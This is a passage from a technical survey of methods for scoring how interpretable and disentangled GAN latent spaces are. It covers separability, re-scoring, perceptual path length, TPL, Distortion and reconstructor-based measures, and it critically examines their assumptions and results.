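| FID, original images | 43.16 | 52.87 |
| FID, artifact units off | 27.14 | 32.11 |
| FID, random units off | 43.17 | 52.27 |
| Judged more realistic than the original, artifact units off | 72.4% | 79.0% |
| Judged more realistic than the original, random units off | 49.9% | 50.8% |

Removing the artifact units lowers the FID by 37% in one version and 39% in the other, while removing random units makes almost no difference. The FID compares 50,000 real images with 10,000 generated ones that strongly activate the artifact units. These reductions therefore apply to the generator's bad images, and the gain over all its output must be smaller. The preferences come from 20,000 judgements by online workers, with 1,000 images per method.

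The experiment is good evidence that a small group of units can cause a visible feature of an image. It does not test the concept labels, because people chose the units by eye, without using segmentation classes. An automatic search flagged 20 units whose most activating images had a high FID, and 10 of these were among the 20 chosen by hand. Switching off the flagged units gave an FID of 27.6, almost as good as the manual choice.

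### Scores built on attribute classifiers

A segmentation network can't outline attributes such as a face's smile or age, so researchers use classifiers that judge the whole image. The separability score of Karras and colleagues, whose results for several generators appeared earlier, uses such classifiers.

They trained 40 classifiers on labelled celebrity photographs, one for each attribute. For each attribute they generated and classified 200,000 images, then dropped the half with the least confident classifications. They then used a linear support vector machine to fit the flat boundary between codes with and without the attribute. The score is

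$$\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{40}H(Y_i\mid X_i)\Big)$$

where $Y_i$ is the classifier's label for attribute $i$ and $X_i$ is the side of the boundary on which the code lies. The conditional entropy $H(Y_i\mid X_i)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once one knows the side.

Suppose there are only two attributes, each present in half of the images. If one attribute's boundary is right for 90% of the codes on either side, its entropy (with natural logarithms) is 0.325. If the other attribute's boundary is right for 99%, its entropy is 0.056. The score is then $\exp(0.325+0.056)=1.46$. This equals the product of one factor per attribute, here 1.38 and 1.06. A perfect boundary contributes a factor of 1, and a useless one contributes a factor of 2.

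Multiplying 40 factors makes small differences look large. If all 40 attributes were balanced and equally separable, StyleGAN's score of 3.79 in W would mean the boundaries misclassified about 0.5% of the codes. The score of 170.29, for the input space of the traditional generator with a mapping network, would mean they misclassified about 2.8%.

Rare attributes hardly affect the score. An attribute present in 2% of images contributes at most 1.10, even if its boundary is useless. Mao, Lou and Yuan (2019) encountered a related problem in *TunaGAN*, where a classifier can be very accurate on an unbalanced attribute by predicting the majority class. They scored StyleGAN for gender, beard and glasses. Beard had the best separability in all four of their comparisons, but with their neural-network method, beard edits looked worse than gender or glasses edits.

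Their figures also depend on the type of boundary. For Z, the overall score fell from 5.42 with a linear boundary to 2.51 with a small neural network, and for W it fell from 3.85 to 1.69. Some of the drop may be due to the amount of data, since they trained the neural network on 20,000 examples and the linear model on 3,000. One of their linear factors is 2.21, which is impossible for a yes-or-no attribute if entropy is calculated with natural logarithms. They presumably measured entropy in bits, in which case their scores are not comparable with those of Karras and colleagues.

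Separability has a more basic limitation: it does not penalise two attributes for sharing a boundary. If every woman in the generated images wore lipstick and no man did, a single boundary could separate the images perfectly by both gender and lipstick, and the score would be perfect. Separability is therefore closer to DCI's informativeness with a linear predictor than to DCI's disentanglement.

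### Moving the code and scoring again

Re-scoring tests a direction by editing a face along it and comparing a classifier's scores before and after. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), the first version of the InterFaceGAN work, edits a latent code $z$ by adding a multiple of the vector $n$ perpendicular to an attribute's boundary, $z_{\text{edit}}=z+\alpha n$. *InterFaceGAN* applied re-scoring to 2,000 images for a Progressive GAN and for both Z and W in StyleGAN. Moving along an attribute's direction reliably changed that attribute's score but could also change the scores of others.

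A table with the moved attribute in the rows and the scored attribute in the columns is laid out much like DCI's importance matrix. But the table's entries come from interventions, so a latent dimension that merely correlates with an attribute gets no credit.

When two directions $n_1$ and $n_2$ are not perpendicular, researchers can remove the overlap by moving along $n_1-(n_1^{\top}n_2)n_2$ instead of $n_1$. If the overlap $n_1^{\top}n_2$ is 0.6 and attribute scores change linearly with the code, a unit step in the corrected direction does not change the second attribute and changes the first by 80% as much as a unit step along $n_1$. A low off-diagonal score might therefore reflect the researcher's correction as well as the organisation of the latent space.

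*GANalyzer* (2023) reports that the attribute and identity scores of its edited faces also depend heavily on the step size $\alpha$. Too small a step changes little, while too large a step can move the code outside the region where the generator produces faces. Mao and colleagues found that large steps in W produced images that no longer looked like faces, whereas equally large steps in Z still produced faces. A classifier will still return a smile score for an image that no longer looks like a face. A fair comparison of two generators would require steps that are equally large relative to the spread of their codes, and ideally results for several step sizes.

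Li, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs via Correlation Analysis*, apply a similar test to every latent dimension. They move one dimension at a time, in $m$ small steps forwards and $m$ backwards, and record the probability $S$ that a classifier assigns to a class such as "sandal". Their score averages the changes from step to step. The part for forward movement is

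$$\left|\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\big(S^{k}-S^{k-1}\big)\right|=\frac{|S^{m}-S^{0}|}{2m}$$

The intermediate values cancel, so only the endpoints matter. A dimension that turned a shoe into a sandal and back again would contribute nothing. The method measures the effect of an intervention, so it is closer to re-scoring than to separability. Despite its name, it does not use a correlation coefficient.

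They tested a generator with 100 latent dimensions on small pictures of clothes. For each class, only a few dimensions had a large effect. As a check, they searched for the combination of changes that affected the class probability most. The two sets of dimensions overlapped by 0.75 on average, ranging from 0.4 for one class to 1.0 for another. Both searches used a classifier to measure success, so this agreement does not show that the classifier was right.

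### Training units to keep one concept each

In *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Networks*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2022) tried to build interpretable units into the generator. Without using concept labels, their method sorts the filters of one layer into groups with similar activation maps. Each filter computes one channel, so it corresponds to a unit. An extra term in the training objective encourages each filter to be active in the same places as the rest of its group and in different places from other groups. Another term helps keep the images realistic.

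They applied this method to StyleGAN and BigGAN, using faces. With 24 groups, the 512 filters of the chosen layer covered 11 concepts, such as mouth, eyes and hair. More groups gave more detailed concepts. Because the objective compares positions, it suits parts of a face better than properties like age. In the StyleGAN version, swapping a group of activation maps between two images changed the shape of a part, while its colour depended mainly on later layers.

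To measure success, the researchers swapped the mouth, eyes or chin between pairs of generated faces. Ten volunteers then tried to pick which of four images contained the swapped part. They were right 64% to 84% of the time for the StyleGAN version, depending on the part, and 82% to 92% of the time for the BigGAN version. The better of two earlier methods reached 45% to 56%, and guessing would give 25%.

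A second measure divided the average squared change in pixels outside the part by the change inside it, using hand-drawn outlines on 100 images. A lower ratio is better. For mouths, it was 0.06 for the StyleGAN version and 0.19 for the better earlier method. The third test swapped whole faces and used a face-recognition network to check whether the result still matched the person in the source image. It matched in 90.3% of 2,000 pairs, against 89.2% for the best competing method.

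These tests show that groups of filters can control recognisable parts. Because each swap exchanges a whole group, they do not show how consistently a single filter represents one concept, which was the stated aim. The comparisons are also with other editing methods, so they do not show how much the extra training contributed. Grouping and swapping the unmodified generator's filters in the same way would have shown this. Counting matched units before and after the extra training, as in GAN Dissection, would have been another direct test.

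The training also worsened FID, which rose by 46% for StyleGAN (from 12.86 to 18.81) and by 36% for BigGAN (from 41.81 to 56.74). Li, Yao and colleagues nevertheless describe this as a small loss of realism.

### Concept content as one number

The methods so far score each concept, unit or direction, or combine those scores by counting or adding. In *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) propose a single interpretability score for an image encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers.

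The usual approach is to train a separate linear classifier, or probe, to predict each concept from the encoder's output. Laina and colleagues object that a plain average of the accuracies ignores that some concepts are harder to predict than others. Separate probes can also miss combinations of concepts. In their example, an encoder puts red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles into four clear clusters, arranged so that no straight line separates red from blue. The colour probe is right only half the time, even though each cluster contains a single combination of colour and shape.

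Their method, reverse linear probing, predicts in the opposite direction. It first sorts the encoder's outputs into $K$ clusters, usually 1,000, and then trains a linear model to predict an image's cluster from its complete list of concept labels. The score is an estimate of the mutual information between cluster and labels:

$$I(\text{cluster};\text{labels})=H(\text{cluster})-H(\text{cluster}\mid\text{labels})$$

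The model's prediction error on new images gives an upper bound on the last term, so the estimate tends to be too low. The unnormalised information rises with the number of clusters, so encoders have to be compared at the same $K$. In the tests, the normalised score correlated strongly with the standard measure, linear classification accuracy on the ImageNet collection of photographs, but the two rankings differed. For example, the encoder OBoW scored higher than DINO (71.5 against 68.7) but had lower classification accuracy (73.8% against 75.3%).

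Applying this to a generator would require choosing what to cluster, as well as replacing real photographs with generated ones. Codes in Z come from a single bell curve and don't form natural clusters, so the clustering algorithm would divide them more or less arbitrarily. Clustering the style parameters or the activations of a middle layer would make more sense.

A bigger problem is that the clusters depend only on distances between codes, so rotating a perfectly disentangled code would not lower the score. To measure control by single dimensions, one could divide the values of each dimension into bins and use these instead of clusters. The result would still be a correlation, so one would also have to move a code from one bin to another, as in re-scoring, and check that the labels change as predicted.

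### Concepts that the vocabulary lacks or the classifier misreads

All these scores depend on a predefined list of concepts and on a network's ability to recognise them. Bau and colleagues measured how this dependence affects dissection. They showed online workers the image regions that most activated each of 512 units in a living-room generator, and asked them to describe each unit in one or two words. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. Dissection gave a confident label to 154 of these units, and most raters accepted 149 of the labels.

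The other 47 units, 23% of those that people could name consistently, had no confident label. One was active on the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures. A person recognises these bars at once, but the segmentation network has no class for them, so the score would count this unit as uninterpretable.

The errors may also go the other way. If this was the same living-room generator as in the table of layers, dissection counted 245 units in layer 4 as interpretable, including at least 91 for which people had not agreed on a word. Many of these units' labels were probably for halves of objects, such as the top of a ceiling, which have no common name.

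Segmentation errors can also raise the count of concepts. In distorted images from an older bedroom generator, the segmentation network found sky, ground and buildings. Ignoring units whose most activating images were especially unrealistic removed these labels. Without this correction, a worse generator could appear to contain a greater variety of concepts.

A missing concept affects the other scores differently. Separability has no term for an attribute without a classifier, so a tangled attribute missing from the list does not worsen the score. In reverse linear probing, a missing concept makes the clusters look less meaningful. Laina and colleagues found two clusters that both fitted the ImageNet label "French horn" and became easier to tell apart once the vocabulary included people. They therefore combined labels from many sources and used trained classifiers to supply most of the labels.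 They argue that the classifiers' errors matter little compared with the other noise in the measurement.

That may not hold for separability. If each of the 40 classifiers mislabelled 2% of the images at random, even a latent space with perfect boundaries would score about 50. StyleGAN scored 3.79, so random errors must have been much rarer, at least among the confidently labelled images that remained. Systematic errors, like the lipstick classifier's, are harder to notice because a boundary in the latent space can reproduce them. Karras and colleagues used the same classifiers for all their generators, which makes the comparison fairer but does not remove a bias that favours one generator's images. They also trained the classifiers on a less varied set of faces than they used for the generators.

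A larger vocabulary would help with missing concepts. *CoSy* (2024) describes CLIP-Dissect, which names units in vision networks by comparing them with a long list of words. It uses CLIP, a network that relates images to text, so nobody has to label the images. It could perhaps find a word for the generator's letterbox unit, but it averages each activation map over all positions, which discards the spatial evidence that dissection uses. *CoSy* also points out that CLIP is itself hard to interpret. Collecting the words from annotators would avoid that problem, but they would have to repeat the labelling for each new generator.

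## Scores that need no labels

Concept scores depend on a vocabulary that may have gaps and on classifiers that make mistakes. A label-free score would avoid both problems, and researchers could apply it to any generator, even one trained on unannotated images. But images alone do not determine which latent code is readable.

### What images alone cannot settle

Rotating a bell-curve code does not change the distribution of images, as the earlier smile example showed. This is because the probability density of a code $z$ is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert z\rVert^2/2)$, which depends only on the code's length, and a rotation $R$ does not change lengths. The generator $G'(z)=G(Rz)$ therefore produces the same distribution of images as $G$. Even if $G$ has one factor per dimension and $G'$ mixes them, nobody could tell from the images, however many there were, which generator made them.

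Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extend this argument beyond the bell curve. Their theorem covers any code with at least two dimensions that are statistically independent and have a density. For every such code there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$, from the set of possible codes to itself, such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ and

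$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq 0\quad\text{for all } i,j \text{ and almost every } u.$$

The condition on the derivatives means that every new dimension depends on every old one, so the two codes are completely entangled. Because $z$ and $f(z)$ have the same distribution, a generator that uses $f(z)$ can produce the same distribution of images as one that uses $z$.

The proof turns any such code into a bell curve, rotates it and turns it back. It first replaces each entry of the code by its percentile, then replaces the percentile by the value that has this percentile in a standard bell curve. It multiplies the result by an orthogonal matrix $A$ (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection) that has no zero entries. Finally it reverses the first two steps. These steps treat each dimension separately, so all the mixing comes from $A$. The proof also supplies the matrices, which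 have the form $A=I-2vv^{\top}$ for suitable vectors $v$ of length 1. With $v=(\sqrt{0.1},\sqrt{0.9})$, for example,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\\-0.6&-0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose an algorithm is given only images and finds a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to $z$. The same images could have come from $f(z)$, and the representation is entangled with respect to $f(z)$. The algorithm cannot determine from the images whether they came from $z$ or $f(z)$.

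The theorem applies to arbitrary data, but real images may have structure that favours one solution. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that inductive biases, or built-in preferences for some solutions, may be enough in practice. The method has to prefer certain solutions, and these have to be the right ones for the data.

The theorem covers the case where only the images are available, but someone who scores a GAN also has the generator. $G$ and $G'$ are different functions, and moving one dimension at a time shows the difference, but not which of the two is more readable. For example, a colour can be described by its red, green and blue parts or by its hue, saturation and brightness, and an algorithm cannot determine which description a person wants. Every label-free score therefore depends on an added assumption about what makes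 dimensions readable.

A score that needs no labels can assume that readable dimensions are statistically independent. The mutual information score that Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues used in 2025 to choose the size of their model appears to make this assumption. It may be informative for a VAE, whose encoder can produce dependent dimensions. It would be useless for a GAN's input code, since the dimensions of a bell-curve code are independent after every rotation.

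Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 VAEs on seven datasets and tested several quantities that need no labels, including the reconstruction error, the training objective and the estimated dependence between latent dimensions. Some of these correlated with supervised scores, but in no consistent pattern.

They also tried choosing a method's settings on a dataset with labels and using them elsewhere. When they kept the dataset and the supervised score but changed the random seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% with a different dataset, and to 54.9%, only slightly better than chance, when the score was different too. Even with a good setting, it would still be necessary to tell good training runs from bad ones.

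### Smooth changes

Karras and colleagues based perceptual path length on the assumption that images change smoothly as one moves through a well-organised latent space. If a feature appears partway between two codes but is in neither end image, they take this as a sign that the space is entangled.

Their measure of change is a perceptual distance $d$. It compares two images by their features in VGG16, a pretrained image classifier, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. No one has to label the generated images, but the score does depend on a network trained with labels and on a sample of human judgements. For the space W, the score is

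$$l_W=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\,d\big(g(w_t),\,g(w_{t+\epsilon})\big)\right],\qquad w_t=(1-t)\,w_1+t\,w_2.$$

Here $w_1$ and $w_2$ are two random codes from the mapping network, $g$ is the part of the generator after that network, and $t$ is a random position between 0 and 1. The step $\epsilon$ is one ten-thousandth of the path. Halving a small step reduces $d$ to about a quarter, so dividing by $\epsilon^2$ makes the result nearly independent of the step size. For Z the path is an arc instead of a straight line, because the codes there all have the same length. The researchers crop the images to the face and average over 100,000 samples, and a lower score is better.

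A straight line between two codes in W may pass through regions that the mapping network never reaches, where the generator produces poor images. Karras and colleagues therefore also calculate a version of the score using only the ends of the paths.

| Generator | Space | Full path | Ends only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, no mapping network | Z | 412.0 | 415.3 |
| Traditional, 8-layer mapping network | Z | 896.2 | 902.0 |
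| Traditional, 8-layer mapping network | W | 324.5 | 212.2 |
| Style-based, no mapping network | Z | 283.5 | 285.5 |
| Style-based, 2-layer mapping network | W | 217.8 | 199.9 |
| Style-based, 8-layer mapping network | W | 234.0 | 195.9 |

Adding a mapping network to the traditional generator makes path length much worse in Z, but path length in W is better than in the original Z. Separability follows the same pattern. The two scores can also disagree. Deepening the style-based generator's mapping network from two layers to eight improves separability from 6.25 to 3.79 but makes the full path length slightly worse.

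The two scores differ more sharply on noise inputs, which add random values to the channels at every layer so that the generator can vary details such as the placement of individual hairs without using the latent code. When Karras and colleagues added these inputs, the path length fell from 446.2 to 200.5, but separability hardly changed (3.61 to 3.54). The shorter path seems to come mostly from removing fine detail from the code, which does little to make the remaining factors easier to separate.

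Perceptual path length also does not solve the rotation problem. If we multiply every code in W by the same invertible matrix and have the generator first undo the multiplication, straight lines between codes stay straight and produce the same images in the same order, so the score does not change. A space with one factor per dimension can therefore have the same path length as a space in which every dimension mixes all the factors. The score can show that a latent space is badly curved, but it cannot show that the individual dimensions are meaningful.

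*OOGAN* (2019) similarly objects that path length reflects how linear a change is and cannot show whether the change combines several factors. It adds that a dimension with no effect on the image would get the best possible score. It proposes measuring how differently the dimensions affect the image instead. On celebrity faces, however, this measure depends on labels because it uses a version of VGG fine-tuned on 40 labelled attributes.

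### Simple changes along each dimension

To distinguish a matched code from a mixed one, a score has to treat the latent dimensions differently from other directions. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2021), in *Where and What?*, do this by assuming that a readable dimension makes a perceptually simple change. For example, changing only the colour of a wall should look simpler than changing the colours of the wall and floor together.

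They first tried this on a model of 3D shapes in which one dimension controlled wall colour and another controlled floor colour. They rotated the two axes by various angles, moved along one of the rotated axes in small steps and added up the perceptual distances between successive images. The total had a local minimum whenever the rotated axes lined up with the original dimensions.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the test for the other pairs of factors in this dataset and for 21 pairs of facial attributes. Most pairs showed the same pattern, except shape with size and some pairs that included the horizontal angle of the face. They suggest that the models for these exceptions were imperfectly disentangled or that one large change hid a smaller one.

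Whether mixing two factors increases the total depends on how the perceptual distance combines them. Suppose a one-unit change in either colour gives a distance of 1. A one-unit step at 45 degrees changes each colour by 0.71. If the two distances add, the step has a distance of 1.41, and the mixed dimensions score worse. If they combine by Pythagoras' theorem, the distance is still 1, and the rotation doesn't affect the score. The local minima are therefore evidence about this perceptual distance, and a different one might not produce them.

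The score that Zhu and colleagues built on this result is called traversal perceptual length (TPL). For latent dimension $i$ it is

$$\mathrm{tpl}_i=\mathbb{E}_c\sum_{c_i}\mathrm{dis}\Big(G(c_{\setminus i},c_i),\;G\big(c_{\setminus i},c_i+\tfrac{8}{N}\big)\Big),$$

where $c_i$ moves from −4 to 4 in about $N$ equal steps, $c_{\setminus i}$ stands for the other dimensions, which stay fixed during each pass, and $\mathrm{dis}$ is a perceptual distance computed with VGG16. The overall score is the sum over all active dimensions, those for which $\mathrm{tpl}_i$ reaches a chosen threshold. Lower is better.

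To test TPL, Zhu and colleagues calculated it for 1,800 VAEs of six types that Locatello and colleagues had trained on dSprites, a dataset of simple white figures that vary in shape, size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. The table gives TPL's rank correlation with each of four supervised scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that TPL and the supervised score rank the models in the same order.

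| Models | Score tested | β-VAE score | FactorVAE score | DCI disentanglement | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,800 | TPL | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| More than four active dimensions | TPL | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| All 1,800 | FactorVAE score | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| β-TCVAE only | TPL | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| β-TCVAE only | UDR | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

UDR, an earlier label-free score, compares models trained with different settings and seeds, on the assumption that well-disentangled models resemble each other more than entangled ones do. TPL agrees better with DCI and MIG than UDR does, and it needs only one model.

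The correlations over all 1,800 models are modest because around 250 models with the best TPL scores had encoded only three of the five factors. A model that doesn't encode a factor has one fewer change to add up, so its total is lower. Excluding models with four or fewer active dimensions raised all the correlations to between 0.45 and 0.72. This cut-off works because dSprites has five factors, which Zhu and colleagues knew in advance, but nobody knows how many factors a collection of photographs has.

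There is much less evidence for GANs. Zhu and colleagues trained their own GAN with 30 random seeds and kept the ten runs with the best TPL. Compared with ten unselected runs, the average FactorVAE score rose only slightly, from 92.0% to 93.4% on the 3D shapes and from 83.5% to 84.2% on dSprites. The standard deviation fell more, from 6.5 to 3.3 points on the 3D shapes and from 6.9 to 4.2 on dSprites, so TPL may be more useful for avoiding bad runs than for finding the best one.

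Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that image quality can bias TPL. TPL usually ranks a generator of blurred images above one that produces more detail, even if the two are similarly disentangled, because blurred images differ less from one step to the next. They recommend also using a quality measure such as FID, to exclude models that achieve a low TPL by producing poor images.

One of their own experiments illustrates the problem. Their GAN limits the effect of each latent dimension to an area made up of a few rectangles, and they varied the number of rectangles on celebrity faces:

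| Rectangles | FID | TPL | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.2 | 8.2 | 40.0 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 38.9 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 35.8 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 29.2 |

The version with a single rectangle has the best TPL and path length but the worst images. Its dimensions may really be simpler, or they may just have less effect on the images, and neither label-free score distinguishes between these possibilities.

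The perceptual distance also weights some kinds of change more heavily than others. In a face generator, one dimension clearly controlled colour saturation but had a very low $\mathrm{tpl}_i$. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to VGG16 being more sensitive to high-level content than to colour. A slightly higher threshold could exclude such a dimension from the score. They set the threshold separately for each dataset, at 0.01 for dSprites, 0.3 for celebrity faces and 0.5 for the Flickr portraits.

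### Directions that are the same everywhere

If a face generator has a direction for smiling, moving any latent code along it should make the face smile. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022) base a score called Distortion on this idea in *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation*. They assume that the important directions in a disentangled space are the same everywhere, so a space scores worse the more these directions differ between codes.

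They apply it to the eight layers of StyleGAN's mapping network. For a given code and layer, they calculate how the layer's output changes when $z$ changes very slightly in each direction. A singular value decomposition then gives perpendicular output directions, sorted by how strongly the output moves along them. Most of these movements are tiny. In W, the 150th of the 512 is about 0.5% as large as the first.

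A statistical test picks out the movements that are too large to be noise. Their number, $k$, is an estimate of how many different ways the image can change at that code. For one face, $k$ was 44. These $k$ directions span the local tangent space, the flat space that best approximates the latent space around the code.

Choi and colleagues compare the tangent spaces $T$ and $T'$ at two codes using the principal angles between them, $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$, which are all zero when the spaces coincide.

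$$d(T,T')=\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i^2},\qquad \text{Distortion}=\frac{\text{average } d \text{ for random pairs of codes}}{\text{average } d \text{ for close pairs of codes}}$$

Two planes in ordinary space that meet along a line at 60 degrees have principal angles of 0 and 1.05 radians, so the distance between them is 0.74. If this were the average for random pairs and the average for close pairs were 0.2, Distortion would be 0.74 / 0.2 = 3.7. A value near 1 means that distant parts of the space differ no more than neighbouring ones. But because Distortion is a ratio, a space whose tangent spaces varied greatly even between neighbours would also score close to 1.

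Distortion does not use the images or any part of the generator after the chosen layer. It thus avoids the biases of VGG16 and of attribute classifiers, but it further assumes that the directions in which the mapping network moves the code most are also the ones that matter for the image. Choi and colleagues found some support for this in StyleGAN2, where the image changed most along the first directions and much less along those near or beyond the estimated $k$.

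They first checked whether Distortion predicts how well fixed directions work. They edited images along the main GANSpace direction, which is the same for every code, and along the strongest local direction, which they recalculated each time. The difference in FID between the two, based on 50,000 edited images for each, measures the quality lost by using a fixed direction. Its correlation with Distortion was 0.98, 0.81 and 0.70 in three StyleGAN2 generators, one trained on cats and two on faces.

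Each of these correlations is computed across the layers of one mapping network, so it has at most eight data points. Even if the layers were independent, a correlation of 0.70 from eight points would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.94.

The comparison with a supervised score has the same limitation. Choi and colleagues computed DCI for the layers of three StyleGAN generators trained on the same face dataset, using 10,000 codes and 40 attribute classifiers. Low Distortion and high DCI are both good, so the two should be negatively correlated. They report a strong negative correlation for two of the generators and a moderate one for the standard StyleGAN2, where layers with high Distortion had low DCI but DCI varied considerably among layers with low Distortion.

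They explain that Distortion compares tangent spaces, whereas DCI depends on the particular dimensions within them. Two codes can have identical tangent spaces even if every dimension mixes several attributes. Rotating a layer's output rotates all the tangent spaces together and leaves the angles between them unchanged, so the rotation changes neither Distortion nor path length.

Distortion may still help someone decide which layer to edit. Layers 7 and 8 had the lowest values in all the StyleGANs tested. Layer 8 outputs W itself, but in StyleGAN2 layer 7 had even lower Distortion. When Choi and colleagues moved along GANSpace directions in layer 8, opening the mouth also lengthened the nose, which did not happen in layer 7. These are selected examples from one generator, and Choi and colleagues did not test whether Distortion can rank different generators.

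### Changes that are easy to tell apart

The scores in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (Voynov and Babenko, 2020) come from a method for finding directions in a trained generator's latent space. Voynov and Babenko observed that random directions usually change several factors at once, which makes their effects hard to distinguish. So they looked for a set of directions whose effects are as easy as possible to tell apart, and expected many of these to be interpretable.

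The $K$ candidate directions are the columns of a matrix $A$. The method generates one image from a random code $z$ and another from the same code moved by a distance $\varepsilon$ along direction $k$. A second network, the reconstructor, receives both images and predicts $k$ and $\varepsilon$. Training adjusts the reconstructor and the directions together to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,k,\varepsilon}\big[L_{cl}(k,\hat k)+\lambda L_r(\varepsilon,\hat\varepsilon)\big],$$

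where $L_{cl}$ is the penalty for naming the wrong direction, $L_r$ is the error in the distance, and $\lambda$ is usually 0.25. The generator itself does not change. Reconstructor classification accuracy (RCA) is the share of image pairs for which the reconstructor names the right direction. To score random directions or single latent dimensions in the same way, Voynov and Babenko keep those directions fixed and train only the reconstructor.

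They also wanted a label-free measure of whether an individual direction is readable. Direction variation naturalness (DVN) assumes that a natural factor should divide real images in the same way as generated ones. It involves four steps:

1. Move random codes forwards and backwards along the direction, and train a small classifier to tell the two sets of images apart.
2. Use this classifier to label real images.
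3. Train a new classifier on the real images with these labels.
4. Test the new classifier on the original generated images. Its accuracy is the DVN.

If the direction adds thickness to handwritten digits, the first classifier should sort real digits by thickness, and the second should learn the same distinction. If the change has no counterpart in real images, the second classifier should be unable to learn it. Guessing would give a DVN of 0.5. But a direction that changes two natural factors together could also have a high DVN, because the classifiers could use just one of them.

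Eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision then rated the directions. For each direction, they saw ten rows of images, with each row showing the effect of moving one random code in that direction. They judged whether the direction had a consistent effect and whether it changed a single, easily interpreted factor. A direction counted as interpretable to a rater only if both answers were yes. The human rating is the average over raters and directions.

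| Measure | Directions | Digits | Anime faces | Celebrity faces | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA | Random | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| RCA | Latent dimensions | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| RCA | Learned | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| DVN | Random | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| DVN | Latent dimensions | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| DVN | Learned | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Human rating | Random | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
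| Human rating | Latent dimensions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Human rating | Learned | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The learned directions have the highest RCA and the highest human rating on all four datasets. Their high RCA is partly expected, since the method optimizes them to make the reconstructor's task easy. The human ratings are better evidence that directions learned this way also tend to be interpretable, although on celebrity faces they are rated only 0.01 higher than random directions.

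Random directions and latent dimensions are a fairer test of RCA because neither was optimised for it. On digits, celebrity faces and ImageNet, the set with the higher RCA was the one the raters found less interpretable. On anime faces, the reconstructor identified random directions 85% of the time, yet the raters found none of them interpretable. DVN does no better on ImageNet, where random and learned directions both score 0.71, although the raters gave random directions 0.19 and learned ones 0.69.

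RCA also depends heavily on the number of directions. On ImageNet, RCA fell from 0.99 with 15 directions to 0.85 with 120, while the human rating rose from 0.30 to 0.69. Fewer directions are easier to tell apart even when each one changes several things, so RCA values are comparable only for sets of equal size.

Even when sizes are equal, RCA can miss differences in human ratings. On digits, training without the penalty for misjudging the distance gave the same RCA as the usual setting, 0.88, but lowered the human rating from 0.47 to 0.27. Without this penalty, the method can find directions that turn every starting image into the same fixed picture. Such directions are easy for the reconstructor to recognise but useless for editing.

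The human rating has a different limitation. It scores each direction separately, so it doesn't measure whether the directions differ from one another. Of the random ImageNet directions that raters found interpretable, 84% changed geometry, and all of those changes were zooms. A set containing only zooms could get a perfect rating while giving a user only one kind of control. RCA would be low for such a set, which is why Voynov and Babenko report both measures.

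In practice, they use DVN more modestly, to sort the directions after training. A person then looks through examples of each direction and picks out the interesting ones. This takes about ten minutes for 128 directions.

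## What a good score should satisfy

The choice of score can decide which model looks best. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) trained β-VAEs with 36 settings on each of two datasets and ranked them with every score they reviewed. Many pairs of rankings agreed only weakly, and some were negatively correlated. Choosing a score therefore requires criteria that are independent of the scores.

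Many criteria for a good interpretability score come from published lists. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) lists seven for GAN measures in general. A measure should favour realistic images, varied images, and a disentangled and continuous latent space. It should also have known bounds, change little when an image is shifted by a few pixels, agree with human judgments, and need little data and computation.

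Eastwood and Williams describe a good code by the three properties behind DCI. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) independently arrived at nearly the same three. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) uses such properties to test the metrics themselves. A metric should be high for every code that has the property it measures and low for every code that lacks it. Carbonneau and colleagues add practical requirements, such as tolerance of noise. A few more criteria follow from the purpose of scoring a GAN.

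### Range, order and mixing

Borji wants a measure to have a known minimum, maximum and chance value. Carbonneau and colleagues want a random code to get the minimum score and a perfect code the maximum. One can test the minimum by scoring pure noise. With eight factors and eight noise dimensions, DCI disentanglement and completeness were both above 0.3 with a lasso predictor but near 0 with a random forest. The lasso's penalty pushes some weights to zero and leaves others, and this chance pattern looks like structure.

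Worse, Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score can be as high for a noise dimension as for an informative one, because it measures a dimension's mutual information with each factor only relative to that dimension's highest value. Suppose a noise dimension appears to share 0.002 bits with one factor and 0.001 bits with each of two others. It scores 0.75, the same as a dimension that shares 0.2 bits with the first factor and 0.1 bits with each of the others.

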